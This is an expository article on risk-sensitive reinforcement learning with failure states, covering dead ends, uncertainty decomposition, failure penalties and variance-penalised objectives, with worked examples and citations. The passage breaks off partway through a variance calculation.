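# Cautious reinforcement learning with failure states: return variance and uncertain dynamics

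## Why failure states make the average return a poor guide

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to choose a series of actions that collects as much numerical reward as possible. The standard objective is to maximize the expected total reward, which is an average over possible outcomes. Cautious reinforcement learning, also called safe or risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, deals with problems where that average omits important information. In a hospital, on a road or in a chemical plant, a few outcomes allow no recovery, and a designer wants to know how often they happen as well as how they affect the average. An agent can reach such an outcome through bad luck or because it planned with a wrong model of how the world responds to its actions.

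### Decisions, returns and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a distribution of rewards for each state and action, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle these chances, so that the earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi$ gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards:

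$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward or penalty 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its undiscounted value, so discounting also makes a distant failure look mild.

The return is a random quantity, since the same policy can do well on one run and badly on the next. Its expectation from a given state is the value of that state, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s_0 = s]$. When the reward depends only on the state, as Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, assume, values obey the Bellman equation:

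$$V^\pi(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{a,s'} \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

Most planning algorithms are based on an equation of this kind. For each state, the equation passes only the mean return from each step back to the one before, which discards all other information about the distribution of returns.

The average return can leave out a lot, as a farming example in *Safe RL*, a set of summer-school lectures (Petrik, 2023), shows. A farmer decides each season how much pesticide to spray, and the reward is the crop yield minus the cost of the pesticide. Three policies all have an expected profit of 1,000 dollars a season, but their profits are spread very differently around that figure. One episode lasts a year and a failed crop can be catastrophic, so the farmer may not have enough years for the average profit to settle near the expected value.

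### Failure states and dead ends

A failure state is an unacceptable absorbing state. Every action taken in an absorbing state leads back to it with no further reward, so the episode is effectively over. A policy's failure probability is the chance that an episode under it ever reaches a failure state. This risk accumulates over time, so a policy that risks failure with probability 0.001 at each step will have failed by step 1,000 in about 63 per cent of episodes.

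Trouble usually starts before the failure. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) studies patients in intensive care and defines a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome follows with probability one, whatever the later treatments. A patient in a dead end is still alive, and doctors still have treatments to choose between. In a rescue state, by contrast, some sequence of treatments is certain to reach a good outcome. A wrong treatment can take a patient out of a rescue state, but nothing can take a patient out of a dead end.

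Fatemi and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid called Life-Gate. Some cells on its edge are life gates, others are death gates, and one region of the interior consists of dead ends. An agent that enters this region may wander for a random number of moves before it reaches a death gate, but the last decision that could affect the outcome was the one it made in the cell just outside the region. A safeguard that responds only to the failure state, or to the states just before it, can therefore act too late.

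Dead ends can even make the average useless for comparing policies. In the stochastic shortest path problem, every step has a cost and the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. The standard definition requires at least one policy that is certain to reach the goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) considers the case where no such policy exists because dead ends are unavoidable. Every policy then has some chance of accumulating cost forever, so its expected cost is infinite, and the expectation cannot rank a policy that nearly always reaches the goal above one that rarely does.

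### What changes when an error is final

In most sequential problems, an agent can recover from a poor start. It cannot recover from a failure state, because it collects no further rewards. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. The expected return still lets good episodes compensate for a fatal one, because it averages the low return from the fatal episode with the high returns from the others. This is the right calculation for a warehouse robot that occasionally drops a cheap parcel. Whether it is right for a system that treats patients depends on what the designer values, which better optimisation cannot settle.

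Irreversible errors also undermine the way agents learn. Algorithms with formal guarantees usually bound the regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, and they do this essentially by trying everything. Plaut and colleagues show the difficulty with a problem they call Heaven or Hell, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. Trying an untried action may lead to Hell, and avoiding it may mean giving up Heaven, so no algorithm can guarantee a high reward.

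Theorists have mostly assumed the problem away. Some assume that the agent is periodically reset to its starting state, and others that every state can be reached from every other. A third group compares the agent with a reference policy only on the states the agent has reached, so an agent already in Hell counts as a success because the reference policy could do no better from there. The assumption is easy to miss in bandit problems, which have actions and rewards but no changing state. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), bounded rewards are enough to avoid the problem there, because one bad action then loses only a limited amount of reward, which later rounds can make up.

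*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies what happens without such assumptions. It treats the payoff in each round as the chance of getting through that round without catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances and can ask a mentor what to do. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, without catastrophes, the rate of questions can fall towards zero over time while the agent's performance approaches the mentor's. This offers an escape from Heaven or Hell, but it depends on having a competent person to ask.

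Often an agent has nobody to ask and is not allowed to experiment. Fatemi and colleagues note that law and ethics rule out exploring treatments in most clinical settings. In such cases, researchers use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded data. The agent does no harm while learning because it runs no new trials, but the data contain few failures because they come from people who were trying to avoid failure.

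*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) gave this shortage its name. The preprint (Liu and Feng, 2022) estimates that a vehicle as safe as a human driver would travel about $10^8$ miles on average per fatal crash. Liu and Feng also analyze how rarity affects training. Deep reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to move the network's parameters, as an average over samples. Suppose that only a fraction $\rho$ of the samples are safety-critical, and that the ordinary ones contribute nothing to the gradient on average but still add noise. An estimate from all the samples then has at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of an estimate that sets the ordinary samples to zero. With $\rho = 10^{-6}$, the factor is a million. The bound assumes that the size of a sample's noise is unrelated to whether the sample is critical, which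 Liu and Feng find plausible early in training, when the network's weights are still close to random.

Collecting crashes alone would not fix this, because a policy also has to learn from near misses in which the driver did the right thing, and these are more common. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about crash prediction: crash datasets are small, so estimates based on them are sensitive to sampling noise, and high-risk near misses provide much of the missing information.

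The shortage also matters at far less extreme failure rates. A policy that fails with probability 0.01 has about an 82 per cent chance of showing no failures in 20 recorded runs. Estimating that probability with a standard error of one-tenth its size takes about 9,900 runs.

### Death states in the field's test problems

In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) reviewed the problems on which researchers test cautious methods. They narrowed 418 search results to 72 papers published between January 2017 and August 2022, each with at least one experiment. In these papers they identified 178 risk factors, meaning features of a test problem that the agent should avoid or mitigate, and sorted them into 13 types.

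Hazard states, which are unsafe but do not end the task, were the most common type of risk factor, with 36 cases. Death states came second with 32, nearly a fifth of the total. Across 34 papers, 47 of the risk factors made the goal unreachable once they occurred. Failure states are thus a standard part of the field's experiments. Of the 32 death states, 16 were in engineering problems, mostly the control of robots and models, 12 were in toy problems such as grid worlds, three were in computer science and one was in economics. The medical experiments had no death states, and their only two risk factors concerned the variance of the reward over time.

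The most common kind of death state in these experiments is an odd one, however, because it follows immediately and with certainty from the wrong action, and an agent can avoid it entirely once it knows where the danger lies. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also estimated how often each danger strikes once the agent has taken an action that exposes it to the danger. For 112 of the 178 risk factors, the danger always struck. The probability was between 1 and 10 per cent for only four and below 1 per cent for none, while 35 gave too little information to judge. In a grid world, for example, the agent falls into a hole, the simulator restarts the episode, and after enough falls the agent walks around the hole.

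An agent on a real road or hospital ward can't restart after a failure, and the dangers there tend to be rare and partly random, with a delay between the mistake and the harm. Good results on grids with holes are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle a failure that happens once in ten thousand uses. The sample ends in 2022, so newer test problems may be closer to real conditions. Constraints on risk were the most common approach in the sample, with 18 papers, and no paper used a worst-case criterion.

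### Chance and lack of knowledge

An agent can be uncertain about its return for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that chance produces even when the agent knows the dynamics exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the dynamics. In Petrik's farming example, the weather is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, and the pest's response to the pesticide is a source of epistemic uncertainty.

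Ghavamzadeh and colleagues distinguish aleatoric from epistemic spread in returns with two experiments. In the first, a fixed policy is run many times in a single known MDP. The spread of the returns across runs is aleatoric. In the second, several MDPs are drawn from a probability distribution over possible models, the same policy is run many times in each, and only the average return for each model is recorded. The spread of these averages is epistemic. The natural distribution to draw from is the posterior over dynamics, which gives the probability of each transition model given the data.

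The variances from the two experiments add up to the whole. Write $M$ for the model drawn from the posterior and $G$ for the return. Within any one model, the mean of the square is the variance plus the square of the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[G^2 \mid M] = \mathrm{Var}(G \mid M) + \big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid M]\big)^2 .$$

Average both sides over the models and subtract $(\mathbb{E}[G])^2$. The left side becomes $\mathrm{Var}(G)$. On the right, the overall mean $\mathbb{E}[G]$ is the average of the model means $\mathbb{E}[G \mid M]$, so the last term less $(\mathbb{E}[G])^2$ is the variance of those means across models. Hence

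$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid M]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid M)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

This is the law of total variance. Valdettaro and Faisal apply it to MDPs with finitely many states by drawing models from the posterior and computing the exact mean and variance of the return in each one. They compute the variance with a recursion much like the Bellman equation. The variance of the means estimates the epistemic part, and the average of the variances estimates the aleatoric part. With unlimited data, the posterior narrows to a single model and the epistemic part goes to zero, but the aleatoric part generally remains.

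That limit depends on having data about whatever is uncertain. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a constructed example in which the outcome is deterministic, yet no amount of the data the agent encounters in use reduces the uncertainty, and a single observation obtained by other means removes it. Hospital records can have a similar gap. If doctors never give a certain treatment to a certain kind of patient, another ten thousand records from the same doctors will not show what it would have done. The common description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would reduce should therefore specify data of the right kind.

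### Two routes

For example, a vehicle can take a short route, which earns 10 if it arrives, or a long route, which earns 8. On either route, a failure ends the episode with a return of 0. The operator knows from long experience that the long route fails with probability 0.01. The short route has only 20 recorded runs, one of which failed.

Let $\theta$ be the unknown failure probability of the short route, and suppose that before seeing any runs the operator considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. This uniform prior is the Beta(1,1) distribution. To update it, the operator adds the number of failures to the first parameter and the number of safe arrivals to the second. One failure and 19 safe arrivals give a Beta(2,20) posterior, whose mean is $2/22$, or about 0.09.

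The expected returns follow directly:

$$\text{short: } 10 \times \tfrac{10}{11} = 9.09, \qquad \text{long: } 8 \times 0.99 = 7.92 .$$

An agent that maximises expected return takes the short route, even though it estimates that it will fail about nine times as often there as on the long one. It would take the short route at any mean failure probability below 0.208, the point at which the two routes have the same expected return. It would therefore accept failing on one trip in five, because in this calculation a failure means only that the vehicle misses the reward of 10.

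The variances are further apart than the means. When a return is either $c$ or 0, and is 0 with probability $p$, its variance is $c^2 p(1-p)$. That gives

$$\text{short: } 100 \times \tfrac{1}{11} \times \tfrac{10}{11} = 8.26, \qquad \text{long: } 64 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.63 .$$

The long route's variance of 0.63 is all aleatoric, since the operator knows that route's failure probability. The short route's variance of 8.26 has both an epistemic and an aleatoric part. For a given $\theta$, the short route's expected return is $10(1-\theta)$ and its return variance is $100\,\theta(1-\theta)$, so the epistemic part is $100\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ and the aleatoric part is $100\,\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$. Under Beta(2,20), the variance of $\theta$ is 0.00359 and the mean of $\theta(1-\theta)$ is 0.0791, which makes the epistemic part 0.36 and the aleatoric part 7.91, each rounded separately.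 Even with only twenty runs, lack of knowledge accounts for only about 4 per cent of the short route's variance.

The 7.91 is an average over the values of $\theta$ that the operator still considers possible, whereas the chance variation on the actual route depends on the one true value. That variation is 4.75 if the true $\theta$ is 0.05 and 16 if it is 0.2. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes a similar criticism of how machine learning researchers use these terms, with entropy in place of variance. The "aleatoric" quantity they compute from finite data only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and the estimate can be far off.

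Now suppose the operator had collected a different record on the short route. With the same uniform prior, each record below gives the same mean failure probability of 1/11.

| Record on the short route | Posterior for $\theta$ | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure in 9 runs | Beta(1,10) | 7.58 | 0.69 | 8.26 |
| 1 failure in 20 runs | Beta(2,20) | 7.91 | 0.36 | 8.26 |
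| 199 failures in 2,198 runs | Beta(200,2000) | 8.26 | 0.004 | 8.26 |

The total return variance is the same after nine runs without a failure as after more than two thousand runs with 199 failures, even though the two records are very different grounds for a decision.

The variance of the return depends on the posterior over $\theta$ only through its mean, $m$. Let $Y$ be 1 if the vehicle fails and 0 if it arrives. Then $Y^2 = Y$, so $Y$ and $Y^2$ both have mean $m$. The variance of $Y$ is therefore $m - m^2 = m(1-m)$, and the variance of the return is $100\,m(1-m)$. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, split the variance of any two-valued outcome in the same way, into $\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$. More data with the same mean shift variance from the second term to the first without changing the sum.

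As an extreme case, suppose the short route crosses a bridge that may already have collapsed. The operator gives this a probability of 1/11, and nothing else can go wrong. The outcome does not depend on chance, and looking at the bridge would remove all uncertainty about it. The return variance is again 8.26, and all of it is epistemic.

The result applies to returns with two possible values, and the mean it uses is the mean failure probability over the whole episode. If an episode crosses the same hazard twice, the average chance of surviving both crossings is $\mathbb{E}[(1-\theta)^2] = (1-m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$, so the spread of the posterior affects the mean failure probability and therefore the variance of the return. The effect is small with the Beta(2,20) posterior. The mean chance of failure over the two crossings is 0.170, compared with 0.174 for an operator who treats $\theta$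 as exactly 1/11.

The average return of 9.09 does not show that the chance of failure is one in eleven, or that this chance was estimated from 20 runs. Researchers have proposed several ways to account for failure risk and limited data when choosing a route. One method still uses the average return but subtracts a penalty from every episode that ends in a failure state. A second subtracts a multiple of the return variance from the expected return. A third judges a policy by its worst episodes, for instance by their average return, which is called the conditional value at risk. A fourth plans for the least favourable transition models that are consistent with the data. A fifth seeks the highest expected return among only those policies that keep the chance of failure under a stated limit.

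## Maximising expected return with failure priced into the reward

In the two-route example, an agent that maximises expected return takes the short route because a failure costs it only the missed reward of 10. The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty $C$ from every episode that ends in failure. With a mean failure probability of 1/11 on the short route and 0.01 on the long one, the expected returns become

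$$\text{short: } 9.09 - \tfrac{C}{11}, \qquad \text{long: } 7.92 - 0.01\,C .$$

They are equal at a penalty of about 14.5, and above that the agent takes the long route. It still maximises only the average return, so it remains risk-neutral. Defenders of this approach hold that it needs no other form of caution, because the designer can make the agent as cautious as they want by adjusting $C$.

### Why a price might be enough

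The argument starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between gambles. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the theorem's four axioms. Completeness means that a person prefers one of any two gambles or finds them equally good. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B still does when the same chance of C is mixed into both. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The utilities already include any dislike of bad outcomes, so such a person has no further reason to care about the variance of utility.

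Continuity also suggests how to set the failure penalty $C$. The designer states what chance $q$ of failure would make a gamble on the reward of 10 as good as a certain 8. Then $10(1-q) - Cq = 8$, so $C = 2/q - 10$. A designer who would accept at most one failure in 500 should set the penalty at 990, while a penalty of 14.5 implies accepting about one in 12. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points out that such numbers have no meaning on their own, because rescaling or shifting a utility function leaves the preferences unchanged. A penalty of 14.5 can therefore be called mild or severe only relative to the rewards of 8 and 10.

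A utility for whole episodes is not yet a reward that an agent can collect step by step. For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Put the same transition $t$ in front of two possible futures, and the strength of the preference between them may change only by a factor $\gamma(t)$. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward $r$, meaning one that depends only on the latest transition, with

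$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ placed before it. This has the same form as the Bellman equation. A fixed price for entering a failure state fits it without difficulty.

Uncertain dynamics need no separate treatment on this view. Valdettaro and Faisal appeal to Bayesian decision theory, which says that the best policy, given a prior and some data, has the highest expected value under the posterior. An agent with a failure penalty of 20 therefore takes the long route whether its estimate of a 1/11 chance of failure on the short one comes from nine runs or from 2,198. Defenders see this as a merit because they think data should change a decision only by changing the chances of the outcomes.

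The prior still matters, especially when data are scarce. Beta(½,½) is another common default. If the operator uses it instead of the uniform prior, one failure in 20 runs gives a mean failure probability of 0.071, and the break-even penalty rises from 14.5 to about 22. An operator with a penalty of 20 would then take the short route.

### Optimising the posterior expected value

The quantity to maximise is the value averaged over starting states $s$, with probabilities $\rho(s)$, and over models $M$ drawn from the posterior given the data $\mathcal{D}$:

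$$\max_\pi \sum_s \rho(s)\,\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(\cdot \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[V_M^\pi(s)\big].$$

Valdettaro and Faisal use a Dirichlet posterior for each state and action, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes and again works by adding counts to the prior. For any one model, the Bellman equation is a set of linear equations with an exact solution. Let $\mathbf{T}_\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and $\mathbf{r}$ the vector of rewards. Then

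$$\mathbf{v} = (\mathbf{I} - \gamma \mathbf{T}_\pi)^{-1}\mathbf{r}.$$

The algorithm draws a batch of transition models, solves this equation in each, and averages the values. It then computes the gradient of the average with respect to the policy's parameters and adjusts them slightly in the direction that increases the average. Every step uses a fresh batch, so the policy cannot overfit one fixed sample. The method needs no simulated episodes, but the matrix inversion becomes slow as states are added, and the search may stop at a local optimum.

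The policy has to allow random actions. In a single known MDP, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but this no longer holds for an average over several MDPs when the policy has no memory. Valdettaro and Faisal show this with a casino. Each visit to the gaming state costs the player 1. The player can leave, which ends the episode, or play, which either wins 10 and ends the episode or returns the player to the same state. The machine either always pays or never pays, with equal probability, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the player plays with probability $\pi$ on each visit, the average value is

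$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(-1 + 9.9\,\pi - \frac{1}{1 - 0.99\,\pi}\right).$$

Never playing gives $-1$. Always playing gives $-45.55$, because a player without memory keeps playing a machine that never pays. The best choice without memory is to play with probability 0.69, which gives 1.34, because randomness eventually gets the player away from a bad machine. A player with memory would play once and leave after a loss, averaging about 3.46.

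Averaging the transition probabilities first and then planning in the resulting single MDP can give a policy the wrong value. In the casino, the averaged model is a machine that pays half the time, independently on each play. Always playing appears to have a value of about 7.8 in this model, but its actual average is $-45.55$. The model leaves out that all the plays share one machine, so one loss makes the next certain.

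Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define both objectives in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*. In one, the agent faces a single model drawn at the start of the episode. In the other, which they adopt, a new model is drawn from the posterior at every step, which for a fixed posterior amounts to planning in the averaged model. Averaging first can overstate the danger, as it slightly did with two crossings of the same hazard, or hide a disaster, as it does in the casino example.

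Memory is less useful when failure is final, because a crashed vehicle has no later decisions to improve, whereas the casino player can use what the first loss revealed.

### Tests of posterior averaging

Valdettaro and Faisal compared their gradient method with three others. The first treats the observed transition frequencies as the true probabilities, and the second plans in the averaged model, which they call the nominal MDP. The third, by Delage and Mannor, approximates the posterior expected value with a second-order expansion that is accurate only when the posterior is narrow.

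Their gridworld has a goal and a cliff of failure states, and at each step the agent has a fixed chance, here 0.25, of being pushed down whatever it does. They generated 50 datasets of each size. The gradient policy consistently had the higher posterior expected value, especially when data were scarce. This mainly shows that the optimiser works, since posterior expected value is what it maximises.

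The synthetic tests are more informative because they measured performance in the true environment. Each MDP had 5 states and 5 actions, and each dataset contained between 1 and 10 observations of every state-action pair, or 25 to 250 transitions. For each dataset size, Valdettaro and Faisal generated 250 MDPs, trained all the policies and ran them for 1,000 steps in the MDP that had produced the data. The gradient method obtained more reward than the others when data were scarce. The frequency-based and nominal policies caught up as the data grew, and with plenty of data the gradient method could do slightly worse than the nominal policy. Valdettaro and Faisal suggest computing the posterior expected value of both policies and keeping the one with the higher value.

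These tests favour the Bayesian method in one respect, because the true transition probabilities came from a flat Dirichlet distribution and the kind of prior the method uses described them well. The tests also provide little evidence about failure, because any state in the synthetic MDPs could follow any other and an agent could recover from every mistake.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on a larger scale. Most offline methods penalise actions whose effects are uncertain, and the paper illustrates the drawback with two slot machines. The recorded data cover only the first, which pays half the time. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty plays that machine forever. A Bayesian agent with memory tries the second machine briefly and keeps whichever is better, so it risks a small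 loss for a chance at a large gain. This comparison assumes that a brief trial can do little harm, which would be false if the second machine could kill the player.

Ni and colleagues then trained an ensemble of 100 models on each of 33 datasets from simulated robot tasks, and used a single model throughout each simulated run. Their method, which averages over the models without a penalty, had the best mean score on 7 datasets and was broadly competitive on the rest. It was among the best on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets that covered a moderate range of behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets that covered a narrow range. On one of these 15, adding a penalty for disagreement between the models raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

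Careful operators who avoid failure would probably produce narrow data, so the method's weakness on such data matters for safety. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment, which is common in such benchmarks but impossible where trials are forbidden.

### What a price leaves unsettled

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object that a designer who sets a large negative reward for failure cannot tell from its size how often the resulting policy will fail. In the two-route example, every penalty below 14.5 gives an estimated failure probability of 0.09 and every penalty above it gives 0.01. A designer choosing between 14 and 15 could not see this difference from the numbers alone, and in a larger problem the failure probability could jump at any penalty.

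Once there is a policy to evaluate, its failure probability can be computed. Geibel and Wysotzki show that if a failure counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the expected undiscounted total is the failure probability. The designer can then adjust the penalty for failure and try again. But a designer who keeps adjusting until the failure probability looks acceptable has a limit in mind and is using the penalty to meet it.

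Some work sets the price in this spirit, to secure avoidance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers deterministic dynamics in which an unsafe action leads to failure within at most $H$ steps, after which the agent receives $-C$ at every step forever. Before the failure it can earn at most $r_{\max}$ a step, while an agent that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}$. Comparing the two discounted totals shows that safe actions always win if

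$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the required penalty $C$ is 0.11 for $H = 10$ and 1.73 for $H = 100$. The penalty must be larger when failure takes longer to arrive, because later rewards are discounted more. *ROSARL* (2023) has the agent estimate a sufficient penalty while it learns instead of leaving the choice to the designer. Neither penalty measures how bad the failure is. When every available action carries some risk, no penalty, even an infinite one, can reduce the probability of failure to zero.

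Failure penalties set by hand can be badly wrong. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, cite a study in which Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for autonomous driving. Knox and colleagues estimated that even under the most risk-averse of these, driving would still count as worthwhile for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The designers' poor choice of numbers doesn't refute the principle of including failure in the reward, but it does show that a designer should always work out the failure rate a penalty would allow.

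Many people also object to assigning any numerical penalty to a death. Geibel and Wysotzki consider a chemical plant whose return is its yield, and find it inappropriate for that return to include a penalty for an explosion that affects human lives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the objection more general: a single reward cannot represent values that cannot be compared or that share no common scale. Someone who thinks no gain in delivery time could justify any added risk of death rejects the continuity axiom, and someone who thinks the two cannot be ranked rejects completeness.

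The usual reply is that decisions imply a penalty for failure anyway. An operator who takes the short route at a failure probability of 1/11 acts as if the penalty were below 14.5, and one who takes the long route acts as if it were higher. With an infinite penalty, the operator would reject the long route too, since it fails once in 100 trips, and the vehicle would never leave. This reply is strong against the claim that lives have infinite weight in every decision, but weaker against incomparability, because a forced choice need not reveal a stable trade-off, and the same operator's choices may imply quite different penalties on different days.

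### Aims that no Markov reward expresses

A person may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher mean. Economists model this with a concave utility function $f$, which gives each extra unit of return less weight than the one before. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask whether a designer could build such a function into the reward. They prove that if $\gamma \geq 0.5$ and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. So no Markov reward can turn the return $G$ into $f(G)$ for the standard risk-averse utilities, which are exponential, isoelastic (including the logarithm) and quadratic.

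The reason is that a risk-averse choice can depend on what has already happened. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive a further 0 or 1. If the first amount is equally likely to be 0 or 1, always choosing 1 gives a mean return of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first amount always gives a return of exactly 1, which is better if the objective subtracts more than 2 units of return for each unit of variance. This strategy requires remembering the first amount, but for any Markov reward some memoryless policy is optimal.

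There are ways around the theorem. Skalse and Abate note that it covers all trajectories, including those impossible in a given environment. In a tree-shaped problem, where no state can be reached by two paths, a suitable reward can produce any transformation of the return. If the designer only wants to make one particular deterministic, memoryless policy optimal, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a trivial method, which is to give a reward of $+1$ for following the policy and $-1$ for departing from it. But the designer must then know the policy in advance. Skalse and Abate add that learning algorithms rarely reach the optimum in complex problems, so a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

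A more useful reply is to enlarge the state, as Ávila Pires and colleagues do by adding a running record of the reward so far, called the stock. Suppose there is no discounting, $C_t$ is the stock at step $t$, and the agent receives a reward of $f(C_{t+1}) - f(C_t)$ at each step. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total is $f$ of the final stock minus a constant. If the problem has a fixed maximum length and the new rewards have bounded expectations, an ordinary agent that maximises expected reward also maximises expected utility. Skalse and Abate keep the original states, so this does not contradict their result.

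With discounting, the construction works only if $f(\gamma c) = \alpha f(c) + (1-\alpha) f(0)$ for some constant $\alpha$, and exponential utility does not satisfy this. Even when the state includes the stock, a reward cannot express objectives that are not expected utilities, such as the mean-variance criterion. A reward on this enlarged state can make the right choice optimal in the example with two payments, but no such reward ranks all policies by mean minus weighted variance.

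Much of this dispute concerns the size of the return, but a designer who worries only about the crash can penalise the failure state directly with a Markov reward, without using a concave function of the return. A Markov reward generally can't express a limit on the failure probability in the same way. Skalse and Abate show that, outside trivial cases, no single Markov reward reproduces the ranking that comes from maximising one expected reward while keeping another above a threshold. Bowling and colleagues explain the conflict by the axioms that such rankings can violate, independence and continuity. A committed risk-neutral designer will see this as a reason to drop the limit, but a hospital or regulator that has promised one may reject the axioms instead.

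## Penalising the variance of the return

A failure penalty changes the rewards but leaves the agent risk-neutral. Another approach keeps the rewards and changes the criterion. The agent maximises $J - \lambda V$, where $J$ is the expected return, $V$ is the return variance and $\lambda$ is the amount of expected return the designer would give up to reduce the variance by one unit. In the two-route example, the scores of the short route (left) and the long route (right) are equal when

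$$9.09 - 8.26\,\lambda = 7.92 - 0.63\,\lambda ,$$

which gives $\lambda \approx 0.15$. With any larger $\lambda$ the agent takes the long route.

Economists have used this trade-off since 1952, when Harry Markowitz proposed it for choosing investments. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) give the engineering example of a process that deposits material on components, where the manufacturer wants to deposit as much as possible while keeping the components alike. In *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) add that people seem to understand variance well, whereas few people could choose the exponent of an exponential utility by intuition. Computing the variance also requires only the mean of the return and the mean of its square, and both have exact formulas for a fixed policy in a known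 MDP.

### The variance recursion

Sobel published the recursion for discounted returns in 1982. Let $\sigma^2(s)$ be the variance of the return from state $s$ under a fixed policy. The return is $R + \gamma G'$, where $R$ is the first reward and $G'$ is the return from the next state $s'$. Once $R$ and $s'$ are known, the return has mean $R + \gamma V^\pi(s')$ and variance $\gamma^2 \sigma^2(s')$. The law of total variance then gives

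$$\sigma^2(s) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[R + \gamma V^\pi(s') \mid s\big]}_{h(s)} + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\,\sigma^2(s') .$$

The quantity $R + \gamma V^\pi(s')$ is the one-step target, whose mean is $V^\pi(s)$ by the Bellman equation. The variance at a state is thus the variance of its one-step target plus the squared discount times the expected variance at the next state. Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, points out that this is an ordinary value equation with reward $h$ and discount $\gamma^2$. It therefore has the same kind of solution:

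$$\boldsymbol{\sigma}^2 = (\mathbf{I} - \gamma^2 \mathbf{T}_\pi)^{-1}\,\mathbf{h} .$$

As an example, take a machine that is working, worn or failed. It earns 1 in every step until it fails and nothing afterwards, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A working machine stays working with probability 0.9 and becomes worn with probability 0.1. A worn machine returns to working order with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2. The Bellman equation gives values of 8.71 for the working state and 7.27 for the worn state. Each one-step variance follows from the two possible next states:

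$$h(\text{working}) = 0.81 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times (8.71 - 7.27)^2 = 0.15, \qquad h(\text{worn}) = 0.81 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 8.71^2 = 9.82 .$$

The failed state has no variance, so its row and column drop out of the matrix, leaving

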